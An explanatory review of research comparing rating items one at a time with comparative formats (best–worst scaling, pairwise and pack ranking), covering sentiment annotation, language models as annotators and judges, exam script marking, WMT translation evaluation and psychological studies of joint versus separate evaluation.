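Three rounds produce 27 ordered groups, and four produce 81. Sometimes an answer doesn't place both new reviews. If one new review is picked as the most positive instead of the upper marker, the other could still belong on either side of that marker, so the algorithm also needs a comparison between those two.

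Each response places two new reviews, so a round takes about N/2 responses and three rounds take about 1.5N, no more than the ordinary design needs. But Han and colleagues cite an estimate that a best–worst response takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. At that rate, three rounds would take nearly seven times as long as labelling each review once. Han and colleagues judge the method too expensive for large collections.

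Han and colleagues then looked for a cheaper substitute. Workers rated 100 reviews through six interfaces, ten times each. Three interfaces had a single scale, which was either seven labelled points, a slider or a blank line to click on. The other three were versions of these with separate scales for positive and negative feelings. Average ratings from the single slider and the single seven-point scale both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. With only one rating per review, slider ratings came closest to the iterated ranking. The slider was also the fastest, and Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can comfortably rely on direct ratings.

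Their evidence supports the slider as a practical choice, but does not show that it equals best–worst scaling. When the iterated ranking is the standard, no other interface can outperform it. The stars provide an independent check, but for the iterated ranking Han and colleagues report only that the average number of stars rises from group to group, so we cannot compare it with the slider's 0.88. The materials also differ from those of Kiritchenko and Mohammad. A whole review gives a rater much more information than "nothing wrong", and the earlier study found the smallest advantage for best–worst scaling with single words.

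### Language models as annotators

A language model can also make these choices. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, judge the intensity of emotions in tweets. Unlike the human studies, theirs included a control condition in which the model saw four tweets at once but rated each one.

| Format | Prompts | Correlation with human scores |
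|---|---|---|
| Rating, one tweet per prompt | One per tweet | 0.62 |
| Rating, four tweets per prompt | One per four tweets | 0.66 |
| Pairwise judgment | A subset of all pairs | 0.77 |
| Best–worst choice | Two per tweet | 0.78 |

The two rating scores come from the best of the six scales tested. Showing GPT-3.5 four tweets instead of one raised the correlation by 0.04, while asking it to compare two tweets at a time brought the correlation to 0.77. Best–worst choices added another 0.01. Judging by these figures, GPT-3.5 benefited mainly from comparing tweets, and the size of the set mattered little.

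Much of that benefit may still have come from averaging, because the model rated each tweet only once but judged it in eight best–worst sets. The human scores also came from best–worst scaling, and Bagdon and colleagues gave the model the same sets the original annotators had judged. Any distortion from how the tweets were grouped would have affected both the model's scores and the human scores, and so raised their agreement.

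Seeing other tweets did help GPT-3.5 use a 0-to-1 scale with no labels. The correlation was 0.15 when the model rated tweets one at a time and 0.64 when each prompt contained four. The other tweets may have given it reference points for spreading out its scores.

Newer studies have applied best–worst prompts to other material. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with people. The worst text in a set was easier to identify than the best, which the paper attributes to its data. *CHEER-Ekman* (2025), which used the method to classify emotions, found that the benefit of adding more sets had a clear upper limit.

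Licht and colleagues found a way to get better scores without showing more items. They had models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families judge political texts, such as campaign advertisements, on a scale from 1 to 9. The scores bunched on a few numbers, and one Llama model gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8. Pairwise judgments worked better than these raw scores. But a model assigns a probability to every possible score before it answers, and the researchers used those probabilities to calculate an average:

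score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its answer is 7 but its weighted score is 7.4. These weighted scores were better overall than both the raw scores and the pairwise judgments. Part of the apparent advantage of comparison therefore came from the information lost when the model's rating was reduced to a single answer. Weighting requires access to the probabilities, and it helps less when a model puts almost all of its probability on one number. Licht and colleagues also found that smaller models trained on as few as 1,000 human-judged pairs could match or beat the prompted models.

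The choice of numbers on a scale still matters when language models do the rating. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared scores from language models with human scores for sentiment and toxicity on three scales. For toxicity, average scores were off by more than 0.2 points (on a seven-point scale) in 20 percent of the set-ups that used a scale from 1 to 7, but in 73 percent of those that used −3 to 3. For sentiment, the shares were 3 percent and zero. This may be because a scale with negative numbers suits a quality that has an opposite, and toxicity has none.

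Some researchers now give the two formats to different judges. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), people made 718 best–worst comparisons of sentences containing praise, while language models rated the intensity of the praise from 1 to 7. The researchers then rescaled the human scores to the same range. Comparing the two sets of scores tests whether the models rank the sentences as people do, but it is a weaker test of whether the models' ratings are too high or too low, because best–worst scores show only how a sentence compares with the others in the collection.

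## Exam scripts: comparing pairs and ranking packs

Exam researchers have asked judges to rank sets of scripts, the written work that candidates hand in. These sets are larger than the sets of four used in best–worst scaling, and judges rank every script rather than picking only the best and worst. In England, one examiner usually marks each essay using a mark scheme, which describes the work that earns each range of marks. A second examiner might well give the same essay a different mark, so researchers have looked for ways to order scripts by comparing them.

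In the basic version, many examiners judge pairs of scripts, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into a value for each script. The script with the higher value should win 73 percent of the time if the two are one unit apart, and 88 percent of the time if they are two units apart. Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, notes that an examiner's severity cancels out within a pair, as a generous mood does in Thurstone's account.

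Some early evidence for comparing scripts in pairs is weaker than it looks. *The reliabilities of three potential methods of capturing expert judgement* cites a study in which examiners put 66 percent of history pairs and 78 percent of physics pairs in the right order. When they judged grades directly, they matched the original grade less than 40 percent of the time in history and less than 25 percent in physics. These percentages aren't comparable, because an examiner who guessed would order half of all pairs correctly but would match the grade less often than that when there are more than two grades to choose from.

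### Scale separation reliability

Researchers in this field usually measure reliability with a coefficient called scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = 1 − (RMSE / SD)²

SD is the standard deviation of the scripts' estimated values, and RMSE is the root mean square of their standard errors. If SD is 2 and RMSE is 0.6, SSR is 0.91, meaning that about 91 percent of the variance in the estimated values comes from real differences between scripts and the rest from error. If the scripts were more alike, with an SD of 1 and the same RMSE, SSR would be 0.64. The coefficient therefore depends on the mix of scripts as well as the judging.

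SSR also describes the pooled result, not the agreement between individual examiners. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report by the English exams regulator Ofqual, Holmes, Black and Morin (2017) had 12 to 15 examiners compare answers to each of three history questions. SSR was 0.87 or 0.88 for each question. When examiners marked the same questions in the ordinary way, the average correlation between two examiners' marks was only 0.52 to 0.54. This doesn't show that comparison is more reliable than marking, because SSR pools the verdicts of a whole team and the correlations describe single examiners. SSR would also rise if all the examiners preferred neat handwriting.

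### From pairs to packs

Judging pairs is slow and tedious, and an examiner may meet the same script many times. Tom Bramley, of the Cambridge exam organization now called Cambridge University Press & Assessment, therefore developed a method in which examiners rank packs of scripts. Its original purpose was to carry a standard over from one year's exam to the next, and *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* (2021) describes the procedure:

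1. The researchers choose about 50 scripts from each year's exam.
2. They sort the scripts into packs of up to ten, with half of each pack from each year. Every script goes into several packs, in different company each time.
3. Examiners rank each pack from best to worst.
4. A statistical model combines the rankings into one scale, which shows what mark in the new exam represents the same quality as a given mark in the old one.

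A ranking of ten scripts puts 45 pairs in order. Researchers at first treated these as 45 independent comparisons. Holmes and colleagues report Bramley's view that this does little harm beyond inflating the reliability figures. The Plackett–Luce model avoids the problem by treating the ranking as a whole.

### The same examiners with pairs and packs

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two formats. Fifteen examiners judged essays that 16-year-olds had written for an English exam. Each format had its own set of 150 essays, so that examiners wouldn't work faster the second time because they had already read them. The researchers matched the sets by the essays' original marks.

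| | Pairs | Packs of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per examiner | 100 | 8 |
| Average time per task | 3.65 minutes | 30.58 minutes |
| Time per essay on display | 1.8 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Pairs settled per task | 1 | 45 |
| Time per pair settled | 3.65 minutes | 0.68 minutes |

Examiners' speeds varied widely around the averages, with typical times for a pack ranging from under 6 minutes to 95 minutes. Walland and Benton excluded one examiner whose judgements fitted the model poorly.

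They then discarded some of the judgments at random to see what fewer judgments would have achieved. To check validity, they correlated the results with the marks the same students had received for a similar essay in another exam. They also tried a third method, in which examiners rated each essay on two broad criteria without working out a detailed mark.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
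|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 22 | Not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Packs | 3 | 23 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Quick ratings | 3 | 23 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 6 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Packs | 6 | 46 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Pairs | 10 | 46 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 12 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

For pairs and packs, the reliability column uses a variant of SSR, SD² / (SD² + RMSE²), which was more accurate in Walland and Benton's simulations. The reliability for quick ratings is calculated with a different formula, so it is only roughly comparable.

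Packs produced reliable results faster. Three appearances in packs gave an essay about the same reliability as twelve appearances in pairs, in less than half the time. Each appearance in a pack compares an essay with nine others, so those nine linked comparisons gave about as much information as four separate ones. Ranking a pack therefore gave more information than judging one pair, but much less than judging all 45 of its pairs separately would have.

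Packs had no such advantage in the validity check. After 46 hours of judging, packs had higher reliability than pairs (0.90 against 0.75) but a lower correlation with the other essay (0.62 against 0.71). Part of the gap in correlation probably comes from the essays themselves, since the original marks also predicted the other essay less well in the pack set (0.60) than in the pair set (0.64). With all the judgments included, the correlations were 0.64 for packs and 0.74 for pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pairs predicted the other essay significantly better than the original marks for the same essays did, while packs did not. The trial therefore doesn't show that ranking ten essays harms validity, but it gives no sign that it improves judging either.

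Quick ratings did at least as well as comparing pairs or ranking packs for the time spent, even though each examiner scored one essay at a time. Three quick ratings took about as long as one ordinary mark and predicted the other essay significantly better. This suggests that much of the benefit of comparative judgment comes from pooling several opinions.

An earlier study by Benton and Gallacher (2018), which Holmes and colleagues summarize, tested that explanation more directly. Seventeen examiners had marked a common set of English essays, and others had compared the essays in pairs. Benton and Gallacher took the same pairs and used the marks to pick each winner, with a different marker's scores in place of each judge. The scale built from these simulated judgments predicted students' results on related tests at least as well as the scale from the real comparisons, so seeing two essays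 side by side had apparently not improved the examiners' judgment.

### Ranking sixty answers at once

Holmes and colleagues had every examiner rank 60 answers to each history question in a single order, far more than a pack of ten. Six or seven sample answers of known rank served as markers, so an examiner could first find roughly where a new answer belonged and then compare it with its neighbours. Each examiner also judged 60 random pairs.

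The two formats produced very similar orders, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.94. Average marks from ordinary marking correlated at 0.84 to 0.86 with the pairwise order and at 0.86 to 0.92 with the ranking. All three methods predicted candidates' results on the other part of the qualification about equally well, with average correlations of 0.56 to 0.58.

The examiners estimated that ranking took them 14.6 hours on average, or about 15 minutes per answer, with individual totals ranging from 4 to 40 hours. Judging a pair took about 5 minutes. For one question, Holmes and colleagues calculated that about four comparisons per answer, or 10.5 minutes of judging, would predict the other result as well as one examiner's marks. Five comparisons, or 12.5 minutes, would do as well as the average of two examiners' marks. They warn that the statistical model is close to breaking down with so few comparisons.

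### How many comparisons a script needs

A 2019 meta-analysis of 49 studies by Verhavert and colleagues found that an SSR of 0.70 takes about 10 to 14 comparisons per script. A 2025 reanalysis of 101 datasets by Kinnear, Jones and Davies concluded that about 10 are generally enough (reported in Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*). Results for Walland and Benton's essays fit this range, with an SSR of 0.66 after 10 comparisons, 0.73 after 12 and 0.84 after almost 19. After four comparisons, the SSR was negative (−0.62) because the estimated error was larger than the spread of the values.

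Each comparison involves two scripts, so 150 scripts with 12 comparisons each require 900 verdicts. Even then, an SSR of 0.73 means that about a quarter of the variance is error, which is a lot when a student's grade depends on the result.

Reliable results take fewer comparisons when the scripts vary widely in quality and each is compared with others of similar quality. In the simulations in *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales*, reliability passed 0.7 after four comparisons per script and reached 0.93 after 15. The simulated scripts were spread evenly over most of the mark range, and the design paired only scripts whose existing marks were within 20 points of each other.

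### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Most scripts have no marks when judging starts, so adaptive comparative judgment, which Alastair Pollitt developed, uses the verdicts collected so far to estimate each script's value and then pairs scripts with similar estimates. Its reliability figures are high. In a 2009 trial, 54 judges compared the work of 1,000 primary school pupils, and the reliability coefficient reached 0.96 after 16 judgments per script.

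Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello concluded that adaptive pairing itself inflates the reliability coefficient. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. It assumes that all the scripts are equally good and that the judges decide every pair by tossing a coin, so the true reliability is zero.

1. Each script meets five random opponents. Half of the scripts win three or more times by luck, and the evaluator puts them in a top group.
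2. In the matches already played between the two groups, the top group has won 121 out of every 146, or 83 percent, simply because the evaluator sorted the scripts by their wins.
3. Each script now meets 15 more opponents, all from its own group. These matches reduce the standard errors, but none of them can correct the false gap between the groups.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates that the groups are about 1.6 units apart, and SSR is roughly 0.7. If all 20 opponents had been random, later matches between the groups would have split evenly, the gap would have shrunk, and SSR would have been close to zero. The formula inflates SSR because it treats the pairs as if the evaluator had chosen them without looking at earlier results. Real adaptive systems update their estimates after every round, so the size of the inflation will differ.

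Defenders of the method reply that close pairs are more informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first script wins. An evenly matched pair therefore gives almost three times as much information as a pair in which one script wins nine times in ten. Pollitt also addressed the charge of bias in a 2015 paper on how to simulate adaptive judging validly.

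Both sides can be right, since adaptive pairing may both improve a scale and exaggerate the improvement. Agreement with ordinary marks doesn't settle the question. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) obtained a very high reliability coefficient for geography essays, but the correlation with marks was only 0.63. Holmes and colleagues point out that two examiners marking such essays often agree no better than that.

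The simulations of tests with existing marks also paired similar scripts, but chose the pairs from the marks instead of from earlier verdicts. The median coefficient was 0.93, the same as the median true reliability. Pairing similar scripts is therefore safe when the information used to choose the pairs comes from outside the judging. Where no marks exist, a second panel could judge the same scripts independently, and the correlation between the two scales would measure their reliability.

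### Language models comparing exam questions

Language models can also compare the exam questions themselves, to predict which ones candidates will find harder. Test developers usually measure difficulty by trying new questions on real candidates, which is expensive and risks leaking the questions. According to Xiong and colleagues, Raina and Gales (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 judge the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its pairwise judgments correlated with true difficulty at 0.404, compared with 0.183 for its ratings.

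Xiong and colleagues tested six newer open-weight models on 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) and 528 from the exam for physician assistants (PANCE). In the rating format, each model estimated each question's difficulty once, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the pairwise format, each question was paired with at least 40 others, and the model compared their difficulty in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, each question received half a win. A Bradley–Terry model then combined the pairwise results. The table shows correlations with actual difficulty for the 466 USMLE and 370 PANCE questions in the training sets.

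| Judge | USMLE, ratings | USMLE, pairs | PANCE, ratings | PANCE, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Comparing pairs did better than rating in 11 of the 12 cases, but it also used about 40 times as many model calls. With five comparisons per question, Gemma 4's correlation was 0.38 on the USMLE, still above the correlation from its ratings, and 0.40 on the PANCE, slightly below the correlation from its ratings. Even that took about five calls per question instead of one. The prompts also had the models play a candidate when comparing questions but an experienced question writer when rating them. The results therefore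 don't show how much of the difference came from comparing and how much came from averaging or the change of role.

Most models reached about 95 percent of their 40-comparison correlation after only 10 to 15 comparisons, so adding more helped little. Gemma 3's correlation on the PANCE stayed near 0.06 regardless of the number of comparisons. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 82 percent of pairs, but was right only slightly more often than chance.

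The choice of model mattered at least as much as the format. Xiong and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, for a single rating of each question in the separate test sets. Its ratings correlated with difficulty at 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on the PANCE. Gemma 4's pairwise judgments, combined with simple features such as question length, reached 0.425 and 0.450.

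## Machine translation: why five-way ranking was given up

Exam researchers moved from pairs to packs of ten to save time. Translation researchers ranked translations in sets of five for years, switched to rating one at a time, and in 2026 went back to showing several together. These changes happened at WMT, an annual event where research groups and companies run their systems on the same test texts and people judge the translations. WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and became the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016.

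| Year | What WMT's annotators did |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Scored single translations on five-point scales for meaning (adequacy) and fluency |
| 2007 | Used those scales and also began ranking translations |
| 2016 | Ranked five at a time for the official results, while others rated single translations in a trial |
| 2017 | Rated single translations from 0 to 100 for the official results |
| 2021 | Began marking and classifying the errors in single translations |
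| 2024 | Marked errors in single translations, then scored each from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Marked errors and gave scores with several translations on screen |

An overview by the WMT organizers (2016) lists sentence ranking among the methods used every year from 2007 to 2016. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) places the change to single ratings in 2016, but ranking still decided that year's official results.

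### From one ranking to ten pairs

In 2016, annotators saw a sentence in the original language, a human translation of it, and up to five machine translations in random order. They ranked the machine translations from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. The organizers then split each ranking into pairs (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*). If an annotator ranked translation B first, H second, A and F tied for third, and J last, the ranking gave ten results: B beat the other four; H beat A, F and J; A and F tied; and both of them beat J.

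The organizers fed these results into TrueSkill, a rating method first built for online games. It estimates each translation system's strength from its wins, much as a Bradley–Terry model does.

Five-way ranking produced a lot of data. In 2016, 150 annotators completed 32,499 rankings in about 939 hours, or 104 seconds per ranking. Each ranking gave ten pairwise results, for a total of 324,990. Different systems often produced the same translation, so one judgment could count for several systems, which raised the total to 569,287. But the added results involved no further judging, and the ten results from each ranking were not independent of each other.

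Splitting a ranking into pairs also discards the size of the differences between translations. A first-place translation's win over the one ranked second counts the same as its win over the one ranked fifth. TrueSkill estimates a distance between systems from how often one beats the other, but a small flaw that annotators notice every time will then look like a large difference.

The resulting scores are also relative to the other systems in the contest. In 2016, the best German-to-English system and the best Turkish-to-English system both had a TrueSkill score of 0.82. In that year's trial of single ratings, the German system averaged 75.8 out of 100 and the Turkish one 57.1. The ranking scores did not show this gap of 19 points, though the gap is only approximate because different raters may have judged the two languages.

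### How well the rankers agreed

WMT had adopted ranking partly because it promised better agreement than five-point scales. To measure agreement, the organizers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of pairs on which two verdicts match, and P(E) is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These are the averages across languages:

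| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, same pair | 0.330 | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.405 | 0.357 |
| One annotator, same pair twice | 0.407 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.529 |

If annotators preferred each of the two translations in 40 percent of pairs and called a tie in the other 20 percent, their chance agreement would be 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2², or 0.36. The 2016 figures would then mean that two annotators agreed on about 59 percent of pairs, and that an annotator who judged the same pair twice gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time.

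This inconsistency had other causes besides the ranking format. Agreement on Czech-to-English translations fell from 0.458 in 2015 to 0.244 in 2016, and Bojar and colleagues point out that the Czech contests included several systems of very similar quality. The figures for 2012 and 2013 also combine judgments from researchers and crowd workers, while the later ones come from researchers alone.

### Direct assessment

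From 2013, Yvette Graham and colleagues published work on rating translations on a continuous scale, a method they called direct assessment. A rater sees a machine translation next to a human translation and marks on a line how adequately the machine translation expresses the meaning of the human one. The position on the line becomes a score from 0 to 100. The rater does not see the original sentence and so needs to know only one language. To rate fluency, the rater sees only the machine translation.

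The 2016 trial ran alongside the official ranking and used crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The organizers turned their ratings into system scores in four steps:

1. Each worker rated translations in batches of 100, which included some deliberately damaged copies with a random phrase in place of the original words.
2. The organizers discarded workers who did not score the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals.
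3. They subtracted each remaining worker's average from that worker's scores and divided by the standard deviation, which removed differences in severity.
4. They averaged the adjusted scores of each system's translations.

Only 735 of the 1,307 workers who rated adequacy passed the check, and 168,000 of the 341,520 ratings remained. Of those 735, 98 percent showed no significant difference between their scores for a translation and for an exact repeat. This is limited evidence of reliability, because the test looks for a consistent shift up or down, and a worker whose second scores were randomly higher or lower could pass it. Kappa does not work with 100-point scores, so the trial did not show whether single ratings were more consistent than single rankings.

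In the trial, the two methods ordered the systems similarly. The correlation between the scores from ranking and from direct assessment ranged from 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language directions. A very weak system can inflate such a correlation, however. For Russian to English it was 0.961, but calculating it from the published scores without the last-placed system gives about 0.8. PROMT, a rule-based system, came ninth of ten in the Russian-to-English ranking but fifth in direct assessment.

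The high correlations made the switch reasonable, but they don't show that rating one translation at a time gives better judgments. The rankers were researchers who saw the original sentence, while the raters were crowd workers who saw the human translation but not the original. The raters also had a finer scale, and the organizers removed unreliable raters and adjusted for the severity of the rest. Any of these changes could have made up for a weakness in single ratings or added to a strength.

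Time was another argument. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, a talk at that year's conference, estimated that direct assessment could separate the systems in half the annotation time or less. WMT asked for about eight hours of ranking per system, and Graham thought that 500 ratings, or about two and a half hours, might be enough. Annotators saw about 1,500 translations in eight hours of ranking, at roughly 20 seconds each, and a rating took 18 seconds, so nearly all of the saving came from judging fewer translations. The correlations in the trial were based on an average of 2,666 usable ratings per system, which would take more than 13 hours at that speed.

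### The company of the other four

Direct assessment also addressed a complaint that five-way ranking was unfair. A translation wins more easily against four poor translations than against four good ones, and Bojar and colleagues cite research from 2011 in which chance differences in the competing translations helped some systems and harmed others. A model such as TrueSkill can correct for the quality of the competing systems, but not for context effects. Rating translations one at a time removes both problems, although a rater scoring 100 translations may still judge each one against the earlier ones.

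In 2018, Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser published RankME, a method for judging computer-generated text that still shows raters several texts at once but asks for scores instead of ranks. Raters score each text relative to a reference text and to the others, so their answers give both an order and the size of the differences.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used RankME to compare 20 systems and a baseline that turned structured facts into sentences. Crowd workers saw five outputs for the same facts together. They judged overall quality with the facts in view and naturalness without them, in separate tasks, so that one judgment would influence the other less. The paper reports that RankME produced significantly more consistent ratings than other rating methods. But RankME also uses a different scale, so showing the outputs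 together may not explain all of the improvement.

### Marking errors side by side

As translation systems improved, direct assessment began to fail. Song and colleagues report that it wrongly ranked high-quality human translations below machine output, which led WMT to introduce Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in 2021. In MQM, a trained annotator marks each error and records its type and severity. A major error usually adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, so lower scores are better, and a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7.

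Song and colleagues tested whether MQM works better with two translations on screen. They also tested a simpler format in which annotators marked no errors and only said which of two translations was better and whether it was much better. Professional translators judged news texts from WMT's 2023 contest, and the same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators agree perfectly.

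| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

For German, asking raters to choose the better translation hardly raised agreement. Having them mark errors with both translations in view raised it more, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side format raised agreement significantly. For the longest third of the Chinese texts, agreement on errors was lower when raters saw two translations (0.171) than when they saw one (0.202).

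Annotators became much more consistent in marking an error that appeared in two translations of the same sentence when they saw the translations together. The share of such errors that they marked in both rose from 27 to 68 percent for Chinese and from 45 to 79 percent for German. But consistency also rose for translations that never appeared together, from 27 to 47 percent for Chinese and from 46 to 64 percent for German, so about half of the improvement can't come from seeing the same error twice on one screen. Song and colleagues suggest that the comparisons sharpened the annotators' standards in general. Practice may also explain it, since the single-translation judgments date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024.

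All three formats ordered the systems the same way in each of the five Chinese pairs. For German, the simple choice reversed one of the five pairs, but that difference was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues estimate that the simple choice costs about a third less than MQM, so it is attractive when an evaluator needs to rank systems but doesn't need a list of errors.

### Three translations on one screen

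By 2025, WMT used a lighter method called Error Span Annotation for all but two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Annotators mark major and minor errors without classifying them by type, then score the translation from 0 to 100. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes and made the resulting scores the standard for testing automatic metrics. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the published data contain 102,060 annotation items and cover 48 systems.

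In the contrastive version, raters still score each translation, but they see several translations of the same document together. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators on English-to-Japanese translations from nine machine systems and one human. Unlike the 2016 trial, the main experiment changed only the number of translations on screen and kept the scale, instructions and interface the same. Disagreement is the average gap between two scores for the same translation. Stability is how closely the ranking of systems from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it.

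| Translations on screen | Seconds per paragraph | Errors marked per paragraph | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with oneself | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which cut the time per paragraph by 31 percent. Some of the saving comes from reading the original text only once, but annotators also marked about a fifth fewer errors, so the time per marked error fell by only 13 percent. The drop in disagreement also needs correcting, because the average gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 22.4 points with one translation on screen to 18.7 with three. If annotators use a narrower range of scores, their scores differ less even when they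 agree no better about which translation is best. Stability, which depends only on the order, barely improved.

In a smaller experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, clearer guidelines and a scale with described levels reduced disagreement between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points when one translation was on screen. Showing three translations instead of one reduced disagreement by a similar amount, 3 points.

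The human translation came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. Comparison may have helped them recognize good human work that direct assessment had undervalued, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to confirm this.

Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether the old complaint that a translation's score depends on the translations shown beside it still applied. The same translation scored about half a point lower on average beside stronger translations than beside weaker ones. In Song and colleagues' study, a GPT-4 system was shown beside two different systems and received almost the same error score both times. Half a point could still matter between closely matched systems, so Zouhar and colleagues choose which translations appear together at random, which spreads the effect evenly.

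## How added options change a judgment

When Zouhar and colleagues showed the same translation beside stronger or weaker ones, its score changed by about half a point on average. Psychologists and consumer researchers have found much larger effects, some of which reverse people's preference between two items. This can happen when people see a second item beside the first, or when a third option joins a pair.

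### From one item to two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students in Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and named a salary for each, which psychologists call joint evaluation. Others saw only one candidate, which is separate evaluation. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a review of such experiments, give the average salaries:

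| | 70 programs, grades 3.0 | 10 programs, grades 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students offered the more experienced candidate $2,000 more than the other candidate when they saw both, but $5,900 less when each student saw only one. Higher offers to the experienced candidate accounted for $6,400 of this $7,900 change. Hsee's explanation is that students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but could not tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw 10 beside it. Students who saw one candidate rated their understanding of the grades at 3.7 and of the experience at 2.1, on a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). According to the evaluability hypothesis, which generalizes this result, comparing options leads people to give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone.

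If a second item changes a judgment mainly by supplying missing information, a reference point should have the same effect. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. Students who saw one player offered $212 for the clearer one and $256 for the larger one, while students who saw both offered $228 and $204. Hsee then told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent across the market. With that information, students who saw one player offered $222 and $177, almost the same as the $222 and $186 from students who saw both.

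The number of items shown can matter more than the form of the answer. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people preferred gambles with widely varying payoffs when they evaluated them one at a time, but preferred steadier gambles when they evaluated them together. The preference for the riskier gambles held whether people chose a gamble to play or set a selling price.

There is no correct answer for the programmers, but separate evaluation can also favour an item that is plainly worse. In Hsee (1998), people who each saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. A replication with 403 people, summarized in SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025),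 again found that people who saw only one item valued the worse one more highly. The effects in three experiments ranged from 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. There was weaker evidence that people who saw both items preferred the better one.

Comparison can also mislead by making a difference look more important than it is. People who compared selling 80 books with selling 160 expected a larger difference in happiness than was found between the ratings of people who each imagined only one outcome. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2021 study that confirmed this for differences in quantity, but classes the study's overall results as mixed.

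### An assertive tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how LLM judges are affected by differences they should ignore, such as tone. The judges were two small and two large open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench and also scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and told it not to change the facts. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35 percent of pairwise judgments, but in only 9 percent of cases when the judges gave scores. All three styles had almost the same effect.

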